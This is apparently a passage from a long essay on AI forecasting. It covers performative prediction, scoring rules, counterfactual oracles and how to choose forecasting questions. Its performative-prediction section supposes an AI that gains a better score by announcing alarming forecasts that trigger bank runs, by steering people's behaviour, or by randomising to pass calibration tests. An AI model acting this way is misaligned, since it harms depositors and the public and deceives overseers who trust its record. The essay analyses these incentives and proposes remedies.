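Lee and colleagues combined all nine of their measures into one score. It had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks, so stronger models were generally better forecasters. But in May, three of the same researchers had reported that stronger models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and then suddenly stop (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*).

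The researchers showed models the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics, as bare numbers, and asked for a range of possible values up to 210 steps ahead. Each epidemic later peaked and declined after a public-health intervention. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. The negative correlation recurred in records of Covid-19 (−0.54), US house prices (−0.67), hyperinflation (−0.59) and, at the longest horizons, measles before vaccination (−0.41).

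The stronger models identified the explosive growth and raised the upper ends of their forecast ranges to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it extrapolated the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

Whether this looks like failure depends on the score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90th percentile of Q, a value the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. The penalty is 0.1 × (Q − y) if the outcome y is lower than Q and 0.9 × (y − Q) if it is higher. If there are 1,000 cases, the penalty is 900 for a Q of 10,000 and 99,900 for a Q of a million. A yes-or-no question about whether there will be more than 5,000 cases doesn't measure that difference. When Merrill and colleagues turned the models' ranges for Freeciv into answers to such questions, the stronger models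 did better again (+0.50). The yes-or-no score is the right one if the mayor only needs to know whether the water will top the wall, but she should care about the size of the error if she has to order beds for the injured.

The November results don't fit this well. None of the nine measures got worse with capability, and the models' high estimates were too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in Freeciv at the longest horizon, and 82% of the time after 20 weeks on the same measles records that the May paper had used.

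The numbers in both papers may be correct. The November measles analysis did not test whether stronger models did worse, and a model can forecast too low in most seasons while a few forecasts that are far too high account for most of its average error. But that would conflict with the May paper's explanation that stronger models overshot in routine seasons. In Freeciv, the May result was clearest for treasuries, which usually collapsed at some point, and the November paper included no numerical questions about treasuries. The November paper's simulated epidemics also came with a description of the disease. In the May paper, naming the subject had reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The evidence supports a narrow warning about extrapolating explosive growth, especially from unlabeled numbers, rather than a general rule that stronger models are worse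 at forecasting disasters.

### What a game can show about a real storm

Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. This is plausible for errors that come from a general habit such as overreacting to news, which doesn't seem specific to Freeciv, but less plausible for errors that come from not knowing the game's rules.

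Models that did well in the November simulations also tended to do well on Metaculus's FutureEval, with a correlation of 0.90 across 18 models. The correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37. Much of the agreement with FutureEval could reflect general capability, and the correlation of 0.59 that remains after adjusting for it could be due to chance. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and real-world forecasting scores, but each comparison included only four to six models. These results suggest that the simulations can distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones, but the mayor can't use them to determine how far to discount a particular estimate of her evacuation's effects.

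The models also had less information than the simulator, whose "true" probabilities depend on everything in the saved game, including details missing from the report. Even an ideal reader of the report could not have matched those probabilities. There is also no useful human comparison, because the ten people on whom Lee and colleagues tried their questions in June produced combined forecasts about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers.

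Even 1,000 replays are too few to estimate the probability of the rarest disasters. In Micropolis, 826 questions were about events that never happened in any replay, and the true probability of such an event could still be as high as 0.3%. Freeciv's civilizations also follow fixed rules, while people in the mayor's town may refuse to evacuate because the last evacuation turned out to be unnecessary.

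## Forecasts that change what they predict

Announcing a forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. Researchers call a forecast that does this a performative prediction. For example, if an AI tells a mayor that somebody will probably drown tonight and she evacuates the town, then probably nobody will drown. Scoring rules usually assume that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes nobody involved in the forecast can influence the event.

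### Bank runs and flood warnings

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that it can't repay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank can't repay them. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumor can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right.

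A forecast can also make itself false, as when a warning of flood deaths leads people to leave the town in time. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy", now more often called "self-defeating". Some US school districts produce such forecasts on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. Suppose a system gives each of 100 students a 60% chance of dropping out. If the schools do nothing and 60 drop out, its Brier score is 0.24. If the schools respond with extra teaching that reduces the number to 30, its score worsens to 0.30.

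The same prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. One of Merton's examples is a student who is so sure of failing that he worries instead of studying, and fails. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers a teacher whose warnings of failure could make students study harder. But if too many warned students pass, the warnings look false and students stop listening, so the teacher might do better to say nothing. Levmore argues that it is often hard to know in advance which effect will be stronger, and that this makes good forecasters hard to identify.

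### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

Let f(p) be the chance of an event once people have heard the forecast p. The forecast is accurate after its announcement if:

f(p) = p

Such a forecast is self-consistent or, mathematically, a fixed point of f. It isn't obvious that one exists, because a forecaster who allows for people's reaction has to publish a different number, people react differently to that number, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, recall that this infinite regress originally led to the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting hopeless.

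In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. In a square with p along the bottom and f(p) up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve for f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because f has no jumps, a pencil can trace the curve without leaving the paper, so the curve must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast there is self-consistent.

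Suppose the chance that somebody in the mayor's town drowns is 40% if residents hear that there is no danger, and 2% if they hear that a death is certain, because nearly all of them leave. If the chance falls linearly as the forecast p rises, it is f(p) = 0.40 − 0.38p, and the self-consistent forecast is 29%. Hearing that forecast, just enough people leave to lower the chance from 40% to 29%.

The function f is plausibly continuous when thousands of people decide separately, but less plausibly so when one mayor decides for the whole town. If she evacuates everyone whenever the forecast is at least 20%, then f(p) is 40% for forecasts below 20% and 2% for all others. Every forecast below 20% is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no public forecast can be accurate.

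Even when there is a forecast that would stay correct after publication, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know f, how the outcome depends on the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

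There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who want to do the opposite of everyone else, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who want to do the same as everyone else, such as depositors in a bank run. When nearly everyone is like the depositors, expectations fulfill themselves, so the forecast that comes true depends on which one people believe.

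### How a good score can reward causing a bank run

Suppose an AI publishes the probability of a run on a particular bank. If it announces less than 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore match the resulting chance of a run. The expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for announcing 10%, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for announcing 99%. Lower Brier scores are better, so the AI scores much better by announcing 99% and causing a panic.

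The Brier score is proper, so it normally rewards honesty. It fails here because of a term that was harmless before:

expected score = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The second term is fixed when a forecaster can't influence the event, but here the AI can reduce it by making the event more certain. Switching to another proper score doesn't solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a yes-or-no question has several self-consistent forecasts, the one with the best score is always the highest or the lowest.

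Somebody checking the AI's record would find nothing wrong. If it announced 99% for 100 such banks, about 99 would suffer runs, so its calibration would be perfect. About 89 of those banks would have escaped if it had announced 10%. Its discrimination would be zero because all its forecasts were the same, but it could raise that by announcing 99% for only 50 banks, chosen at random, and 10% for the rest. In Murphy's split of the Brier score, its discrimination would then be 0.198, well above the 0.071 of forecaster A, who was good at telling which storms would flood the town. The AI would seem to know which banks were weak, although its own forecasts had caused most of the runs.

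A financial journalist who knowingly caused bank failures by predicting them would be to blame for the lost savings, even though the forecasts came true. Practical wisdom includes taking responsibility for the effects of one's words. A forecasting score can't measure this, because it compares the forecast with an outcome that the forecast helped to cause. A developer could accidentally train an AI to behave this way, even if the AI had no wish to harm banks, by rewarding it for accuracy on forecasts that depositors had read.

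### Models trained on outcomes they have influenced

Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its predictions start to miss. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyze what happens when the model itself is changing the data. They distinguish two goals:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that follow its own release. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
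- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the outcomes that follow its own release.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that displays a video more prominently when its model predicts that a visitor will like it. Suppose visitors watch 70% of certain videos when the model forecasts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that share by 2 points. If the model forecasts 70%, visitors watch 74%. After retraining, it forecasts 74%, and they watch 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at a stable point of 75%, where visitors watch 75% and the expected Brier score is 0.1875. But a forecast of 83.3% would get a better (lower) score of 0.1833, even though visitors would watch only 76.7% of the videos, because the extra prominence makes their behavior more predictable. A model can improve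 its score by finding out what people will do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by moving them toward more predictable behavior, which they call "steering".

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, γ is the least the penalty for errors curves around its minimum, and β is the most the penalty's slope can change when the model or the data change slightly. For a single probability scored by the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that changing the forecast always moves the true chance by a smaller amount. In the video example, the true chance moves a fifth as much as the forecast, so each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining error.

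The mayor who evacuates when the forecast chance of a drowning reaches 20% violates this condition. If an AI forecasts 40%, she evacuates the town, and somebody drowns on 2% of such nights. After retraining on those nights, the AI forecasts 2%, so she doesn't evacuate, and somebody drowns on 40% of nights. The next retraining returns the forecast to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

Convergence isn't always good either. In the bank example, a model that starts anywhere from 50% upward settles at 99%, and new data keep matching its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a problem's only stable point can be the worst possible choice when each model's effects on outcomes are taken into account.

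Calibration can be just as misleading. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always learn to pass any given set of calibration tests, even if f has jumps. In the mayor's town, for example, the AI could announce 19.9% on a random 47% of nights and 20% on the others. The mayor would evacuate only on the nights with a 20% forecast. Over 100 such nights, somebody would drown on about 20, so the AI would look perfectly calibrated on any test that treats 19.9% and 20% as practically the same. If the AI announced 20% every night, somebody would drown on only 2 of the 100 nights, but the AI would fail the test.

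### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such problems can arise even when f has no jumps and only one self-consistent forecast. For every strictly proper score, there are smooth, mild forms of influence of this kind where the forecaster scores better by announcing a different forecast. Under fairly weak assumptions about f, this is almost always the case.

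They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies:

|p − f(p)| ≤ s × |p − ½|

Here s is the steepest slope of f, in either direction. If residents respond steadily to the flood forecast, s is 0.38. The self-consistent forecast of 29% has an expected score of 0.206, but the AI can improve this to 0.202 by announcing 33.5%, after which the true chance is 27.3%. This exaggeration of about 6 points happens to save lives, because fewer deaths also make the outcome more certain. If s were 0.5, the error could reach 25 points.

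On yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can make the error as small as one likes, but it makes the stakes very uneven. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as no deaths, a few or many, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that it covers only yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

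### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to make sure that the forecast can't affect the outcome on which it is scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI that works like this:

1. The AI gives its forecast, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
2. Usually the forecast isn't hidden. The AI shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.
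3. Occasionally nobody reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI with a proper score.

The AI receives a reward only for hidden forecasts, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody heard from it. In the bank example, its forecast would presumably be 10%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If they published a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. Hidden predictions had no effect. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the network predicted 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5.

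This kind of error is welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. The mayor needs to hear that there is a 40% chance of a death if nobody acts, so that she can act. But if the AI tells every driver which road out of town would be fastest without its advice, they will all take that road and jam it.

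Hiding forecasts can also endanger people. If the town hides one flood forecast in every hundred, its residents have no warning on those nights. The mayor can't ask a second AI, because the first would then be predicting what happens when she follows the second one's advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the AI's own model of the world. Residents then get every forecast, but the forecasts are never tested on a real night without a warning.

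### Competing forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has several AI systems forecast the results of each option and rewards each one for beating the others. An AI gains nothing by steering the mayor toward a more predictable option, because its rivals can predict that option more easily too. Hudson proves that this scoring method removes the incentive to influence her choice, and reports that in a toy environment it made forecasts more accurate and eliminated manipulation that the systems had already learned.

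Competition alone wouldn't protect the bank, because the danger comes from the announcement itself. Suppose an honest AI announces 10%, its rival announces 99%, and depositors believe the rival. The rival then has the better expected Brier score, 0.0099 against 0.80, so competing for the better score would encourage both AIs to make alarming forecasts. Hudson's method fits private advice to one decision maker better than competing public statements.

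### Letting people choose among accurate forecasts

Developers could also stop rewarding the AI for its influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that adjust the forecast toward the outcome's probability while treating that probability as fixed, then update the probability and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to self-consistent forecasts without making the AI prefer one to another. But the forecast the AI reaches then depends on where it happens to start. In their bank example, where the outcome's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Repeated adjustment from a starting forecast of 55% would end at 10%, while starting from 65% would end at 90%.

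It seems better for the AI to show someone responsible what each announcement would do and let that person choose. A bank regulator who learned that both 10% and 99% would prove accurate if announced could easily choose between them. The regulator would have to trust the AI's account of each announcement's effect, though, since only the chosen announcement is ever tested.

The choice is harder when the most useful announcement is untrue. If residents respond steadily to the flood forecast, announcing 60% would reduce the chance of a death to about 17%, compared with 29% for the accurate forecast. But if the mayor announced 60% for a few years and somebody drowned only 17% of the time, residents would learn to discount the warnings, and f would change. She could avoid the dilemma by announcing a conditional forecast: a 40% chance that somebody drowns if everyone stays, and 2% if nearly everyone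 leaves. This stays true however people respond, and residents can see from it why leaving matters.

### How much AI forecasts influence events

Simon wondered in 1954 whether a forecast of victory would attract voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the opponent (an underdog effect). *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes the question as still in dispute, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to early results. An AI that published election forecasts would therefore have trouble estimating how they affect the vote, let alone finding a forecast that stayed accurate after publication.

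AI forecasts can already influence events, though the examples here don't measure how much they do. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another whose company said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Bets on that scale can move prices, which other people then read as forecasts. Alexander also expects businesses to ask AI forecasters how much a project would earn before starting it, so a pessimistic answer could stop the project. He suspects that people who would dismiss a human's forecast of 11% as falsely precise will accept the same figure from a machine, though he doubts that AI forecasts will change public debate much.

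The problem grows with the forecast's audience. If no depositor reads the forecast, f is flat and proper scores work as intended. Forecasting contests are roughly like this, because hardly anyone who could affect the outcome acts on a single entrant's number. Contest results are therefore probably sound in this respect, but they are not evidence of how a system would use an audience of millions if its developer kept rewarding it for accuracy.

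Harford mentions a political objection from Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, who says that the only way to be certain where people will be tomorrow is to "make them be there". Harford is also uneasy about highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. The bank example supports both concerns, because the AI's near-certainty came entirely from its power over depositors. Influence can also be used well, as it is by the schools that help struggling students. But schools are accountable to parents, as a mayor who evacuates a town is to voters. If a company's AI started a bank run by predicting one, the accurate forecast would count in the company's favor.

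## Choosing and framing the questions to forecast

A forecasting score starts to count only after somebody has chosen the question, and the mayor can work out how much that choice is worth. Suppose the chance of a flood is 10%, an evacuation costs 2 million dollars, and a flood that catches people at home costs 40 million. Staying has an expected cost of 4 million, so she evacuates before every such storm and pays 2 million each time. If someone could tell her for certain whether the sea would come over the wall, she would evacuate only before the one storm in ten that floods the town, at an average cost of 0.2 million. The answer would save her 1.8 million per storm. Economists call this saving the value of information:

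value = expected cost of deciding without the answer − expected cost of deciding with it

Now suppose an AI can tell her for certain whether the state governor will visit this week. She would give the same order either way, so the answer doesn't help her decide. Both forecasts get a perfect Brier score of 0.

Most answers only shift the probability of a flood. Say the mayor has time for one phone call tonight:

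- The coast guard can read her the wave height at an offshore buoy. There is a 10% chance that the reading will raise the flood probability to 46%, and a 90% chance that it will lower it to 6%.
- The weather office can tell her whether the wind is turning. There is a 25% chance that the answer will lower the flood probability to 4%, and a 75% chance that it will raise it to 12%.

She would evacuate whatever the coast guard said about the buoy, because both 6% and 46% are above her action threshold of 5%. The call to the weather office is worth more, even though the buoy sounds more informative. At 4%, staying costs an expected 1.6 million dollars and evacuating costs 2 million, so a one-in-four chance of saving 0.4 million makes the call worth 100,000 dollars.

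### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions can be resolved, but they tend to be about small things. Relevant questions are the ones policymakers worry about, such as how robust China's economy and political system are, and a tournament can't score them. Tetlock says some critics would compare his tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. He admits that the tournaments had not rewarded anyone for asking good questions.

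AI benchmarks now attract the same complaint. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, points out that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. The company's clients mostly want a range of outcomes with reasons, while ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions. The piece also says that no benchmark measures the work of figuring out what to ask. Good Judgment sells that work, but the point is fair. Dull questions can still separate good forecasters from bad ones, which is what ForecastBench is for, but its rankings don't show who would make a good adviser.

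Tetlock's remedy is to ask clusters of small questions that bear on a large one. To find out whether China will become more aggressive, for example, tournament organizers could ask whether its forces will clash with Japan's around disputed islands, whether it will try to block US naval forces in part of the western Pacific, and how much it will spend on defense. Each answer should shift the debate a little.

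How far someone's belief should shift after an event depends on how much more likely the event is under one view than under the other. Suppose someone who gives even odds to "more aggressive" thinks a clash is twice as likely if that view is right as if the other is. After a clash, the odds should become 2 to 1, or 67%. Three such events would make them 8 to 1, or 89%, provided that the events are independent once we know which view is right. If a single quarrel over fishing led to all three, the odds should stay close to 2 to 1.

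The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a related objection when Tetlock presented the idea. She said that a government might do each of these things for some passing reason, and the small answers might not add up to anything large. Tetlock agreed that they don't necessarily imply a bigger change and claimed only that they shift the probabilities. That seems right, but somebody then has to judge how the small questions are connected, and scoring the individual forecasts doesn't test that judgment.

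Tetlock also suggests letting opposing camps write the questions. In a dispute over economic policy, each camp would nominate ten or twenty questions that it expects to answer better than its rival, and a camp would win by doing better on both lists. People who care about the large question would then have a reason to find small ones that bear on it. Tetlock doubts that famous pundits would take part, because their fans already expect them to win.

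Imagined scenarios are another source of questions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, who think scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful, while forecasts give too narrow a one. But if the mayor imagines the buses meeting rising water on the inland road, she will think to ask when that road floods.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make the search for good questions systematic. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It works like this:

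1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the main event.
2. The expert thinks of things that could happen by an earlier date, usually 2030, that are at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The expert picks the best one and gives the new probability if it happens.
3. They repeat this for two later dates, which produces a chain of warning signs.
4. A separate team turns each warning sign into a resolvable question.
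5. Forecasters estimate how likely each of these events is, and how likely the main event would be if it happened.
6. The researchers rank the questions by how much the answers would change the forecasters' beliefs, and join the best ones into a tree whose branches show the probability of the main event after each combination of answers.

The ranking uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is:

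H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Say that a forecaster gives the main event a probability of p and the warning sign a probability of c. If the warning sign happens, the forecaster's probability for the main event becomes p₁, and otherwise it becomes p₀. The share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove is:

1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

A shocking event scores low if it is very unlikely, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

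McCaslin and colleagues call this measure "value of information" too, but it measures how much an answer would change beliefs, not how much it would improve decisions. By this measure, the mayor's call about the buoy would remove 16% of her uncertainty about the flood and her call about the wind only 2.4%, even though only the call about the wind could improve her decision. The measure makes sense for a subject like AI risk, where many people face many different decisions, but it can rank questions in the wrong order for one person with one decision.

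The team interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, rated 13 of these along with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Two popular questions, about AI movies and about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

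The result is encouraging but fragile. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It removed 3.55% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, but would have removed only about 0.5% without one person's forecasts. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. The forecasters also struggled at first to give consistent conditional probabilities. Nobody knows whether they will change their minds as they said they would, but the institute hopes to check when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

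A question's value also depends on who is asking. For a separate group of experts who worried about AI risk, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built a highly capable AI that was also demonstrably aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. Such differences can be useful in themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes comparing people's views of the world by looking at which smaller events matter most to each person.

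### How framing changes the answer

After choosing a subject, someone has to decide where a category begins. The mayor's AI might correctly give a "flood" a 30% chance if the word means water on the harbor road, but 10% if it means the sea coming over the wall. McCaslin's team sometimes moved thresholds to keep the probabilities from being too extreme, since people learn little from an almost certain answer. That makes a question more informative to forecasters, but the mayor needs the threshold at the depth where people start to drown.

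Forecasts also depend on which outcomes people have in mind. Tetlock's tournament asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find evidence of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and those who were sure it hadn't gave low probabilities. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium could have got there, which raised their probabilities, and the investigators did find it.

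Leaving out an option can cost more than a poor forecast. The mayor asked whether to evacuate, which suggests two choices, with expected costs of 2 million and 4 million. If moving only the nursing home and the lowest streets cost 0.5 million and reduced the loss in a flood to 10 million, the expected cost would be 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.5 million. Thinking of this option would save 0.5 million per storm over the better of those two, five times as much as the call about the wind.

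Background information can also change a model's forecast, sometimes for the worse. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions, first alone and then with up to ten snippets of earlier news. With the news, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63% to 66% and that of the other three models fell by 2 to 4 points, but these changes are small enough to be chance. Accuracy changed more on particular subjects. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, though each subject had only 25 questions.

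Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and found three recurring mistakes:

- **Recency bias.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day, a model correctly said no. After reading headlines about the index "flirting with 6000", it said yes.
- **Overweighting rumors.** A model was confident that US tariffs on China would not pass 150% by the end of June, until it read speculation that they might.
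- **Definition drift.** A model correctly expected applications for MATS, which it understood as an academic program, to open in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered a question about trucks.

These models are now old, and the researchers added news without testing different wordings of the same question. But they cite Mutschlechner and Jatowt (2025), who found that framing affected models' calibration and which answer they favored. The mayor could prevent definition drift by specifying which wall she means. Rewording the question would not reliably prevent the other two mistakes, which are failures to weigh evidence.

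Newer models can still choose the wrong thing to predict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk. In one case, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely each child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. But past records also include children whose families were investigated and helped. A program trained on all the records would rate a child as safe when similar children had been safe because their families were helped. One remedy is to train the program only on cases that nobody investigated, which works if the records include everything that affected both the workers' choices and the outcomes.

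The table shows how often the models' programs estimated the right quantity.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six earlier models, decision described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, decision described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The plain-language description covered only how the decision affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions. The newer models therefore had the necessary skill but often didn't apply it unprompted. Without guidance, they did best on job training, perhaps because the data come from a famous study that researchers have long used to teach this problem.

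In the child-welfare task, the newer models mentioned the problem in 80% of their unguided answers, but the programs in most of those answers didn't solve it. Many of the answers included a warning about this. An accuracy test on the old records would not have caught the mistake, because the wrong program is built to predict what those records contain. Users may not catch it either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

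### How well AI systems write questions

Writing a clear question is a separate skill, and AI systems have become good at it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company FutureSearch, which started with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. An AI agent read each one, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact criteria. Further agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Months later, three agents looked up each answer, and a fourth was added when they disagreed.

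An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand and found three that nobody could fairly resolve. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write them. With a sample of 100, the true rate of bad questions could be from 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus, but it is evidently not much worse. The system also gave the wrong answer to four of the 100 questions.

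Good Judgment had worse results in its trial runs, where AI systems assumed that nonexistent data existed, wrote ambiguous criteria and missed the political context that makes a question useful. Both accounts may be true, since FutureSearch discarded nearly nine-tenths of its questions. Its early experiments without web research had also produced similar errors, such as asking whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when it had already been delayed to 2026.

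A question can be clear or hard without being important. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of FutureSearch's questions accepted 75%, rejected 8% as flawed, and called 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as only a secondary aim, because it depends on who is deciding. Their set includes 84 questions on hurricanes and extreme weather, such as whether the 2025 Atlantic season would have at least 15 named storms. A mayor could know the answer to that question and still not know how to respond to a particular storm.

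A forecaster can also do well on many of the questions just by knowing that a plan announced by a large institution almost never happens within three months. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which plans are worth watching.

### Scoring the choice of questions

If forecasting scores leave out the choice of questions, a tester could try to score that choice separately, for example by checking whether an AI's own questions improve its forecasts. Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 main ones, then research and forecast those before forecasting the main question. The average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the forecasts made with the smaller questions also drew on more research, some of it two days newer, which may explain part of the gain. A fairer test would compare the agent's questions with smaller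 questions picked at random, researched on the same day with the same effort.

Such a test still measures accuracy, not usefulness. A tester who knows the mayor's options and costs can calculate the dollar value of each phone call and check whether the AI recommends the best one. This is the most direct score available, but someone must first list the options, the possible answers and their probabilities, which is much of the work of choosing questions.

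Decision makers could rate the questions instead. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to ask policymakers whether forecasts were useful and to use the replies when writing the next set of questions. But people tend to rate questions highly when they already worry about the subject. The mayor might dismiss a question about how many nursing home residents need oxygen if she didn't know that the buses don't carry any. An AI can produce ratings more cheaply. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions and filters them by importance, tractability (how much anyone can do about the problem), neglectedness and urgency.

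A third measure is whether a question later changed a plan. This is closer to what the mayor wants but unreliable for single decisions. The call about the wind is worth making even though she will evacuate anyway three times out of four. An alarming question might also change her plan for the worse. And people may ignore a good question. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* says they often ignore even forecasts that are relevant to a decision. A better test would compare the average cost of many decisions made with and without the AI's questions, perhaps in simulated storms. Some important questions have no answer that anyone could look up, so neither this test nor a forecasting score could cover them.

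FutureSearch's roughly 1,400 usable questions show that AIs can come up with forecasting questions. This refutes the literal version of a claim that Ozzie Gooen had earlier listed in *Misconceptions* among those he had heard: "AIs can only answer questions. They can't come up with them." Gooen replies that he hasn't seen such claims rigorously argued, that none of them seems clearly correct, and that he would bet against any of them proving to be a real limit, which is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

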